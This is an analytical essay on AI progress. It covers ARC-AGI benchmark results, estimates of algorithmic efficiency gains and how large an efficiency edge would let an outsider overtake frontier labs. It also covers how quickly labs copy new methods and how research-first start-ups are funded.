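The ARC-AGI tests come closer to comparing a child with a pretrained model. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those that Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model attempted, each with two to six worked examples. Each puzzle has a different rule, but all rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, drops puzzles that a program could solve by brute force and usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle.

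Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI's o3 passed 75 per cent in December 2024. A year later the start-up Poetiq scored 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for less than $8 each by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

The official contest limits hardware and cuts entrants off from the internet, so they can't call a frontier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, entered as an individual.

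Contest entrants can start from open models that others pretrained, as the 2025 winners did. Systems that learn from the puzzles alone are a purer test of data efficiency. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The transformer matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its successor on ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard by December 2026.

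### AlexNot

The cheapest result comes from a system with no neural network at all. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, which solves each puzzle by searching for a short program that explains the examples. It starts from hand-written pattern detectors, makes changes to candidate programs and keeps the best ones. The quality of a program depends on two lengths:

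total length = length of the program + length of a list of its mistakes

Suppose nine cells in a 10 × 10 grid change from blue to red. Listing each cell's position and new colour takes about 10 bits per cell, or 90 in all. If the instruction "turn blue cells red" takes 20 bits and gives the right colour for every cell, it is the better explanation, and it also works on a new grid.

AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists the third-placed team in the 2025 contest at 12.6 per cent and about $0.20 per puzzle, which is more than 5,000 times as expensive. The comparison favours AlexNot, because the contest used private puzzles that entrants had never seen. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning neural system from 2025, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's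 leaderboard, so the two methods seem to solve partly different puzzles.

Much of AlexNot's efficiency, like AXIOM's, comes from knowledge that its makers built in by hand. Case and Danger don't advocate a return to purely symbolic AI, and suggest combining this kind of search with language models. Their second system, AlexNot-ODE, uses the approach to rediscover known equations in physics, biology and business from small, noisy datasets. This is evidence that the approach can be used more widely, but each new field still needs a suitable set of building blocks. Case and Danger also used Claude to help with the code and research, so even this very cheap outsider result depended partly on a frontier lab's model.

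### Counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for the contest.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the scoring compares an AI with people playing for the first time:

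level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a better-than-average first-time player. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that player gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A level can score at most 115 per cent, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and an AI matches the human on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third. Its score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6 = 25 per cent.

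*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched and 7.78 per cent by July. Scores then rose very quickly, and the table gives the results that ARC Prize and Faisal report for the autumn. A harness is the software that runs a model and controls what it retains between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while a provider's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

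| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the harness. This is correct but incomplete, because the harness lets the model remember its own thoughts, as a human player does, but supplies no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out each game's rules, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used these notes to plan. In doing so, a language model built small versions of the world model that LeCun thinks AI needs.

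This weakens the claim that language models can't learn efficiently. Once pretrained, they can learn an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person, at least when the game is small and turn-based. The scoring doesn't count the trillions of words they were trained on beforehand, or what a human player learned in childhood. It also doesn't count thinking time, and the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each.

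Outsiders have done well here too. Zeng and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This method reached 99 per cent on the public games in July, before any lab had an official score above 8 per cent. Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives that contest's limits as one GPU and nine hours. The frontier models had no such limits. The scores aren't directly comparable because the games differed, but a small team with one GPU was not hopelessly behind.

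### What an early signal would look like

A gain in data efficiency would be an early sign of a much better learning algorithm if it persisted as data grew, carried over to other tasks, and did not require a matching increase in computation.

It is hard to tell from small experiments whether a data saving would persist at larger scales. A frontier run of 10^13 tokens is 50,000 times as large as the Stanford experiment. If a fivefold saving at 200 million tokens halved with each tenfold increase in text, it would be 2.5-fold at 2 billion tokens and 1.25-fold at 20 billion, and would disappear soon after that. Savings from methods that get more out of rereading are especially likely to shrink, because there is less need to reread when fresh text is plentiful.

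| Result | Produced by | Persists with more data | Carries over | No matching rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | University researchers | Contest stops at 100 million words | To several language tests, but not to following prompts | Yes, at a small scale |
| Child's camera | University researchers | Not shown | Poorly to new pictures | Yes, at a small scale |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | University researchers | Predicted | Yes, including mathematics | No |
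| NanoGPT Slowrun | Small research group and volunteers | Not shown | Contest measures only loss on text | No |
| AlexNot | Two independent researchers | Starts afresh with each puzzle | To equations, in a separate version | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Frontier lab | Not tested | Yes, to unfamiliar games | No, it depends on costly pretraining |

No result meets all three conditions. The Stanford work comes closest on the first two, but it saves data by using more computation. AlexNot does best on the third, but it relies on hand-written knowledge that a general learner would have to acquire itself.

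University groups and other outsiders produced most of the gains from small datasets, partly because frontier labs have little reason to enter a contest limited to 100 million words. The labs also publish less about how they train their models, so they may have methods that would do well in these tests. A more informative test would be to train a BabyLM winner and an ordinary transformer on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words, with the same computation for both at each size. If the winner still needed only a tenth as many words as the transformer at the largest size, and could also learn a new task from a prompt, it would meet all three conditions. The largest run, with a billion-parameter network and 10 billion words, would need about 10^20 operations, or roughly two or three days on one H100.

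## How large an efficiency edge would cause a jump

A new method must save more computation to put an outsider ahead if the labs have a larger advantage in computing power or their own methods are improving faster.

### The smallest edge that puts an outsider ahead

Suppose a frontier lab trains its best model with F operations and an outsider can afford S. The outsider's method has an efficiency edge of E, so it gets as much from S operations as the lab's current method gets from E × S. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any fixed capability by a factor of g each year. In T years, the lab will get from F operations what would take F × g^T operations today. The outsider is T years ahead if it can match that now:

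E ≥ (F ÷ S) × g^T

If the lab has 100 times the outsider's compute and g is 6, the outsider needs a 100-fold efficiency edge just to match the lab. Each year of lead multiplies the required edge by six, so a one-year lead takes a 600-fold edge and a three-year lead takes a 21,600-fold edge.

A richer outsider needs a much smaller edge. The table still uses g = 6, with F set at 10^26 operations and an assumed chip rental price of $2 an hour.

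| Outsider's training run | Edge to draw level | Edge for a one-year lead | Edge for a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, about $140 million | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| 10^24 operations, about $1.4 million | 100 | 600 | 21,600 |
| 6 × 10^20 operations, three months on one gaming card | 160,000 | 1 million | 35 million |

The value of F is the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If they used three times as much, every edge in the table would triple.

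Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An outsider can measure its own edge only against published methods. If a lab's private methods are three times as efficient as those, an apparent 600-fold edge is really 200-fold, and the lead it gives shrinks from a year to about five months.

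### Faster-growing hardware and copied methods

The labs also buy more chips. If their training compute grows by a factor of h each year, g × h replaces g in the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Growth may have slowed recently, since Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that capabilities improved over the past year without much increase in training compute. If g is 6, the middle row of the next table corresponds to Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

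| Yearly growth in the lab's compute | Edge for a one-year lead | Edge for a three-year lead | Jump if the lab copies a 600-fold edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 21,600 | 3.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1,500 | 340,000 | 2.4 years |
| 4.1-fold | 2,500 | 1.5 million | 2.0 years |

The first two columns of results again assume that the lab has 100 times the outsider's compute. The last column shows what happens when the lab adopts the outsider's method. It gets the whole benefit of the edge, because it has no shortage of compute to make up for. With constant hardware, its jump is:

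T = log 600 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3.6 years

The outsider gained only one year from the same method, so the lab is now 2.6 years ahead of it. That gap is the same for any edge, because it depends only on the ratio of their compute. An edge of 50 would leave the outsider about five months behind the frontier but move the lab forward by 2.2 years. Copying therefore moves the discontinuity to the lab and makes one more likely, since a lab needs an edge of only 216 to jump three years.

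### Where the figure of six comes from

The value of 6 for g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

C = k × log F + b

- C is the model's capability.
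- F is its training compute, and log is the natural logarithm.
- k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same.
- b is the quality of the method and the data.

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because each generation used one training recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement, a lab still using last year's method would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

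The result depends heavily on k. Using only LLaMA 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and his co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

On the same scale, a lab that copied a 600-fold edge would gain 0.168 × log 600, or 1.07 units. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the jump would be about as large as the advance between them, which took more than two years. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year from hardware and methods together, so by that measure too the jump would equal about two years of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, two years of progress at the rate before Claude Mythos Preview would be about 31 points, roughly four times that model's jump.

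Other estimates of g are higher. Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 60-fold. He expects about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200.

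High estimates of this kind partly reflect distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't produce a model better than the larger one, so it inflates g as a measure of how fast the frontier moves.

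The rate may also be rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because the company had also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same kind of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If g doubled from 6 to 12, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute would need an efficiency edge of about 170,000 for a three-year lead.

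### A 22,000-fold gain taken apart

A several-hundredfold efficiency edge is small compared with the field's total progress. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and his co-authors tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it gets. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, including the way it keeps track of word order and the rule that adjusts its parameters. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for three things they hadn't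 tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the answer seems to be that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

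loss − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

They estimated that no model could get the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. A was 86.2 and α was 0.093 for the transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the transformer's avoidable loss by 19 per cent, but the LSTM's by only 14 per cent.

| Where they compared the two | Transformer's edge over the LSTM |
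|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Avoidable loss of 2.5 | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (extrapolated, early transformer) | 352 |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper and differ slightly from those Epoch AI reported. At 2023 scale, a 2022 correction to the balance between network size and amount of text added another 3.7-fold, and the other improvements added 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate.

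This reconstruction is plausible but fragile. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho complains that the conclusions depend on "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. When the researchers changed the difference between the two values of α by a quarter and held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs, which few people have studied.

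The small-scale result needs no such extrapolation and matters more to an outsider. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that, at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress may have added up to a gain of only about 20-fold. A decade of new algorithms would have helped an experimenter with a few chips less than a decade of cheaper hardware, which they estimate gave a 32-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the paper, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew at its historical rate, but only about every 13 months when compute was held at 10^18 operations.

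Some of the growth in measured efficiency may therefore come from running an old invention on more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this greatly distorts the labs' own figures, because he thinks they compare each model with the previous year's methods rather than an LSTM. In his made-up example, a lab trains with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, which suggests a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the lab had kept its compute at the 2025 level, the gain would have been 2.5-fold.

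The threshold here should be based on the larger number, because an outsider has to improve faster than a lab that is also adding chips. The smaller number is relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development on fixed hardware.

### Byrnes's tenfold and the objections to it

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the ablations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates that better learning algorithms have made training at most about ten times more efficient since the transformer, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows for a gain of up to threefold from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, 1.5-fold from five smaller changes and twofold from tricks the study missed.

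This estimate is much lower than the others partly because it covers less. Byrnes counts better data, longer context windows, reinforcement learning and more efficient use of chips separately, though he agrees they matter. He disputes the claim that learning algorithms have improved exponentially. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks Amodei's account implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and suspects double counting. For example, if a company adds chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers may later restore it to 60. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the added chips have already been counted as extra hardware.

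He checks his view against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, for $73. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

An outsider with a hundredth of a lab's compute would need an efficiency edge as large as seven years of cost savings on a small model, including savings from cheaper hardware, to get one year ahead of the lab. This estimate is based on guesses for the individual factors.

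One commenter objects that the ablations left out more than a dozen techniques used in recent Chinese models, and says that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives about a twofold gain on its own. Gundlach replies that his paper covers only the period up to 2023. The same commenter notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two later families of models on a language test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answers that Gopher trained on 20 times as much text from books. Another commenter argues that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

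The last objection is sound if we are asking how far ahead a rival would be. A lab's customers don't care whether an improvement came from an algorithm or from data. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, which the ablations measured, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The threshold should therefore be based on the whole rate at which a lab's models improve, and Byrnes's figure covers only part of that rate.

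| Estimate | Yearly gain | Edge for a three-year lead with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3 | 220 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mostly pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 930 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 21,600 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 100,000 |
| Scher's forecast | 20 | 800,000 |

The middle of the table is probably the best guide, since the first two rows leave out important improvements and the last one includes distillation.

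Byrnes is interested in the dispute less for forecasting language models than for learning whether researchers who have the right basic idea quickly get close to the best possible efficiency, or need thousands of person-years to find many further improvements. If they get close quickly, a new paradigm could soon go from working at all to working efficiently, as he expects. His low estimate supports that view, although he says the analogy isn't strong evidence. The low estimate also means that the history of language models offers no precedent for a very large edge that appears in small experiments.

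### Edges that grow, vanish or reverse

An outsider usually has to judge a method from small training runs, which can make it look better or worse than it would be at larger scale. On a graph of capability against compute, the lines for two methods may have different slopes and cross. The table gives an invented example, in which each row is a higher level of capability than the one above.

| Level | Standard method | Method A | Edge of A | Method B | Edge of B |
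|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^18 | 10^16 | 100 | 10^19 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10^20 | 10^19 | 10 | 10^20 | 1 |
| 3 | 10^22 | 10^22 | 1 | 10^21 | 10 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 0.1 | 10^22 | 100 |
| 5 | 10^26 | 10^28 | 0.01 | 10^23 | 1,000 |

Method A is much more efficient than the standard method on a few chips, but it becomes less efficient above 10^22 operations. Method B starts out less efficient than the standard method, overtakes it at 10^20 operations, and is a thousand times more efficient at the scale of a frontier model. An investor who saw only the small-scale results would therefore back the wrong method.

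Both patterns occur in practice. The fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM would cross at around 10^13 operations if they held that far down, and the LSTM would do better below that point. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts keeps growing with compute, and a paper in which filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts very large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

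*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives multi-query attention as a less obvious example. This way of saving memory did little for the small models on which researchers tested it in 2019, but it became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. In his team's tests on a network of 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates the gain from the transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

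A method like B is the most dangerous kind for an outsider to discover. With it, someone with 10^22 operations could reach level 4, which takes the standard method 10^24, but a lab with 10^26 operations would go three levels beyond its current best. A method like A could still produce a jump if the capability that matters lies below the crossing point. Byrnes's scenario fits neither pattern, because he expects an enormous edge at a scale where the new method already does everything a person can.

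### Byrnes's claim on the same scale

On Byrnes's lowest estimate of the brain's speed, a human childhood takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. If a language model trained with 10^26 operations were as capable as an adult, his method would be about 160,000 times as efficient. The table compares that edge with real efficiency gains and converts each into years of progress at sixfold a year, holding the lab's compute constant.

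| Gain | Size | Jump for a lab that had it all at once | Outsider with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, small runs | 7.9 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years behind |
| Learning algorithms since the transformer (Byrnes) | 10 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years behind |
| Reaching AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 44 | 2.1 years | 5 months behind |
| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 scale | 77 | 2.4 years | 2 months behind |
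| Nanochat over GPT-2, without cheaper hardware | 100 | 2.6 years | Level |
| All language-model progress, 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 5.6 years | 3 years ahead |
| Byrnes's brain-like method | 160,000 | 6.7 years | 4.1 years ahead |

No single invention in the table would have put such an outsider ahead. The only actual gain as large as the one Byrnes needs took a whole field eleven years, and most of it appears only in large training runs. His figure also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. With Carlsmith's preferred estimate, the edge is a factor of about 160, and the outsider's lead shrinks to three months.

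Byrnes can answer that these gains all came from within deep learning. An LSTM and a transformer both learn by backpropagation to predict text, so the difference between them may be weak evidence about the difference between either of them and the cortex. He also expects a brain-like method to depend less on training data and to allow much faster experiments, because each training run would be small. These are reasons to think past gains could be a poor guide, but they don't show how large the edge would be.

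His stronger answer is that the comparison assumes too much of language models. If they need far more than 10^26 operations to match an adult, his method's edge is larger than 160,000. If they level off below adult performance, no amount of compute would be enough, and Gundlach and his co-authors note that the efficiency gain would be undefined. Any method that got past the level where language models stop improving would be a jump, even if it needed 10^26 operations. But if it did need that many, only someone who could afford such a training run could make the jump.

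## Whether the leading labs would adopt the new method first

A lab with more chips gets more out of a copied method, so an outsider's lead lasts only until a leading lab notices the method, takes it seriously and gets it working. In several recent cases, rivals did this between ten weeks and a year after the first impressive result. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how much work remains after that result and how much the outsider has revealed.

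### Why cheaper training usually favours the largest labs

Scott Alexander thinks the labs would catch up easily. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he expects them to look for a new paradigm once language models stop improving with scale. They already have various proposals, so he predicts a few months of confusion while they try these, after which he expects progress to resume where it left off. A lab willing to commit to one could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

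Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training tends to leave the largest developers in front. Cheaper training has an access effect, meaning that more people can afford to reach any given level of performance. For example, training a network to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, meaning that everyone, including whoever was already ahead, gets more from the same budget.

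Suppose a new method makes training a thousand times more efficient and every group gets it on the same day. The last column shows how many operations each group would need to get the same result with the old method.

| Group | Operations it can afford | Worth, with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Start-up | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| Hobbyist | 10^21 | 10^24 |

If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations with the old method, only the lab can produce it that way. With the new method, the start-up can produce it too, but the lab still has a hundred times as much computing power.

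A performance ceiling would change this. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps and smaller groups have caught up. Similarly, if a system trained on one gaming card could already outthink any person, its owner might not need a better system. But Pilz and colleagues also note that a slight advantage can decide a direct contest, such as a lawsuit or a race between stock traders. Even at the ceiling, a lab with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 times as many copies of its system as an outsider with ten.

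The argument also assumes that everyone gets the new method at once. Pilz and his co-authors think that in practice the labs have an advantage here too, because they employ many of the best researchers and have become secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Ideas now spread mainly when employees change jobs. But an outsider can also keep its method secret, and while it does, the labs get no performance effect from it.

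### How long copying has taken

The table gives the delay between a method's first public result and a rival's working version. Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, appear twice because researchers neglected them for years before they worked well.

| Method | First public result | Rival's version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 12 months |
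| Diffusion, from the original idea | Stanford and Berkeley, March 2015 | OpenAI, February 2021 | nearly 6 years |
| Diffusion, from the first high-quality images | Berkeley, June 2020 | OpenAI, February 2021 | 8 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Reasoning models, full release | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
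| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Sapient, June 2025 | Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | 4 months |

The largest company doesn't always make the best use of a new method. Google invented the transformer and had far more hardware than OpenAI, but OpenAI used it more successfully. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a report by the AI start-up investor Radical Ventures, describes OpenAI's decision to bet everything on scaling the transformer as unproven at the time. But the case doesn't show that an outsider can do this suddenly or cheaply. ChatGPT came more than five years after the transformer, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $5.3 billion between them.

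DeepSeek's version of o1 shows that keeping a method's details secret can do little to stop other labs from copying it. OpenAI didn't publish its training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that the model did better with more time to think, which was a strong hint about what to try. DeepSeek already had a capable language model to train this way, though, while a lab copying a brain-like method might have to build everything from scratch.

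The same limitation applies to a claim by another investor. According to NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*, developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. Its examples (mixture-of-experts, long-context attention and distillation from reasoning models) are all changes to language models, which rivals already knew how to build and test.

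Diffusion models are closer to what Byrnes has in mind. For five years they produced worse images than the leading method, and few researchers worked on them. After a group at Berkeley got good images from them, OpenAI had an improved version within eight months. So labs can ignore an idea for years and still copy it quickly when it works. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that a brain-like method might go from its first impressive result to superintelligence in less than eight months.

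### Why the labs might be late

Alexander himself says that frontier labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If he is right, the labs might take longer to adopt an outsider's method that matured now, while scaling still works, than one that matured after language models had stalled.

Two researchers who left large companies describe this lack of interest. LeCun told WIRED that as JEPAs improved inside Meta, the company "had to basically catch up with the industry on LLMs", according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026). The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek of Core Automation said he left OpenAI because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there. Both men were raising money for rival companies, which gave them a reason to make their old employers look complacent. But they also gave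 up senior positions, which suggests they believed what they said.

A lab could also notice the method and dismiss it. If a brain-like learner performs badly until it is nearly finished, as Byrnes expects, a sensible research manager would turn it down in favour of something with better results. The lab could still copy the method later, but it would start late and with nobody who understands it.

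Secrecy is easiest for a group that doesn't need to raise money. A start-up that wants hundreds of millions of dollars has to convince investors. *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, lists what investors look at when a company has no revenue: its founders' careers, the researchers it hires, the computing power it has contracted for, and the internal test results it chooses to show them. Rivals can see the first three and may hear about the fourth. Three people with a gaming PC don't have to convince anyone, though they would still have to choose secrecy early.

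Large clusters would be less of an advantage if the method needed little compute, but they would still help. A lab could test thousands of small variations at the same time, and it could train a better system unless performance stopped improving with more compute. But low compute needs would also let an outsider build a superhuman system without a lab's help. If the first such system gives its owner a decisive advantage, it doesn't matter that a lab could have trained a better one three months later.

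### The outsiders of 2026 and their backers

Investors call research-first start-ups "neolabs". Many of the best-known neolabs working on alternatives have ties to the companies they hope to overtake.

| Company | What it is trying to do | Money | Ties to large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Train AI with less data and compute | $180 million in January; $1 billion in October, at a $6 billion valuation | GV, which is Alphabet's venture arm, and Nvidia are investors |
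| Flourish | Work out how neurons compute so efficiently | $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation | GV is an investor |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation | Google and Nvidia are investors; it runs on Google Cloud |
| Emulate | Build world models | In talks for up to $700 million | Its founders worked on world models at Google DeepMind |

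Flapping Airplanes is the most direct about efficiency, though its immediate aims are modest. Stanciuc reports that it is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that its co-founder Asher Spector thinks getting just 10 per cent more out of each chip would be very valuable. It plans to sell its technology to other companies, and the frontier labs would be the obvious customers.

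Flourish comes closest to Byrnes's idea of learning from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes plans for a neuroscience laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes, that will study cortical columns among other things. Amazon founder Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years. Its stated target is to cut a model's power use more than tenfold, far short of the 160,000-fold saving in training compute that Byrnes's lowest estimate implies.

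Ineffable Intelligence has backing from the British government as well as Google. Muvija M reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the British Business Bank had invested $20 million and that the government's Sovereign AI programme was also investing. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). So it depends on Google, the parent company of a frontier lab, for the hardware it needs to compete with that lab.

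Leonis Capital counts 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Only 16 of them have disclosed any revenue. Most of that money isn't for new paradigms. The count includes makers of humanoid robots, drug-discovery companies and developers of ordinary language models, such as Mistral. Radical Ventures uses a narrower definition and counts just over 40 neolabs, which have raised $40 billion. Those pursuing general intelligence have raised about $15 billion of that, and some of them also build language models.

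These companies are still outsiders in computing power. If Flapping Airplanes spent $1 billion entirely on training runs of 10^26 operations, it could pay for about seven at $2 per chip-hour. Radical Ventures says neolabs typically spend well over half their money on compute, and half would pay for three or four runs. Flapping Airplanes could therefore afford one large attempt, but not the many experiments that frontier labs run beforehand. Those labs have raised nearly $400 billion between them. Money may not be enough either, since Radical Ventures considers guaranteed multi-year access to chips a tighter constraint than capital.

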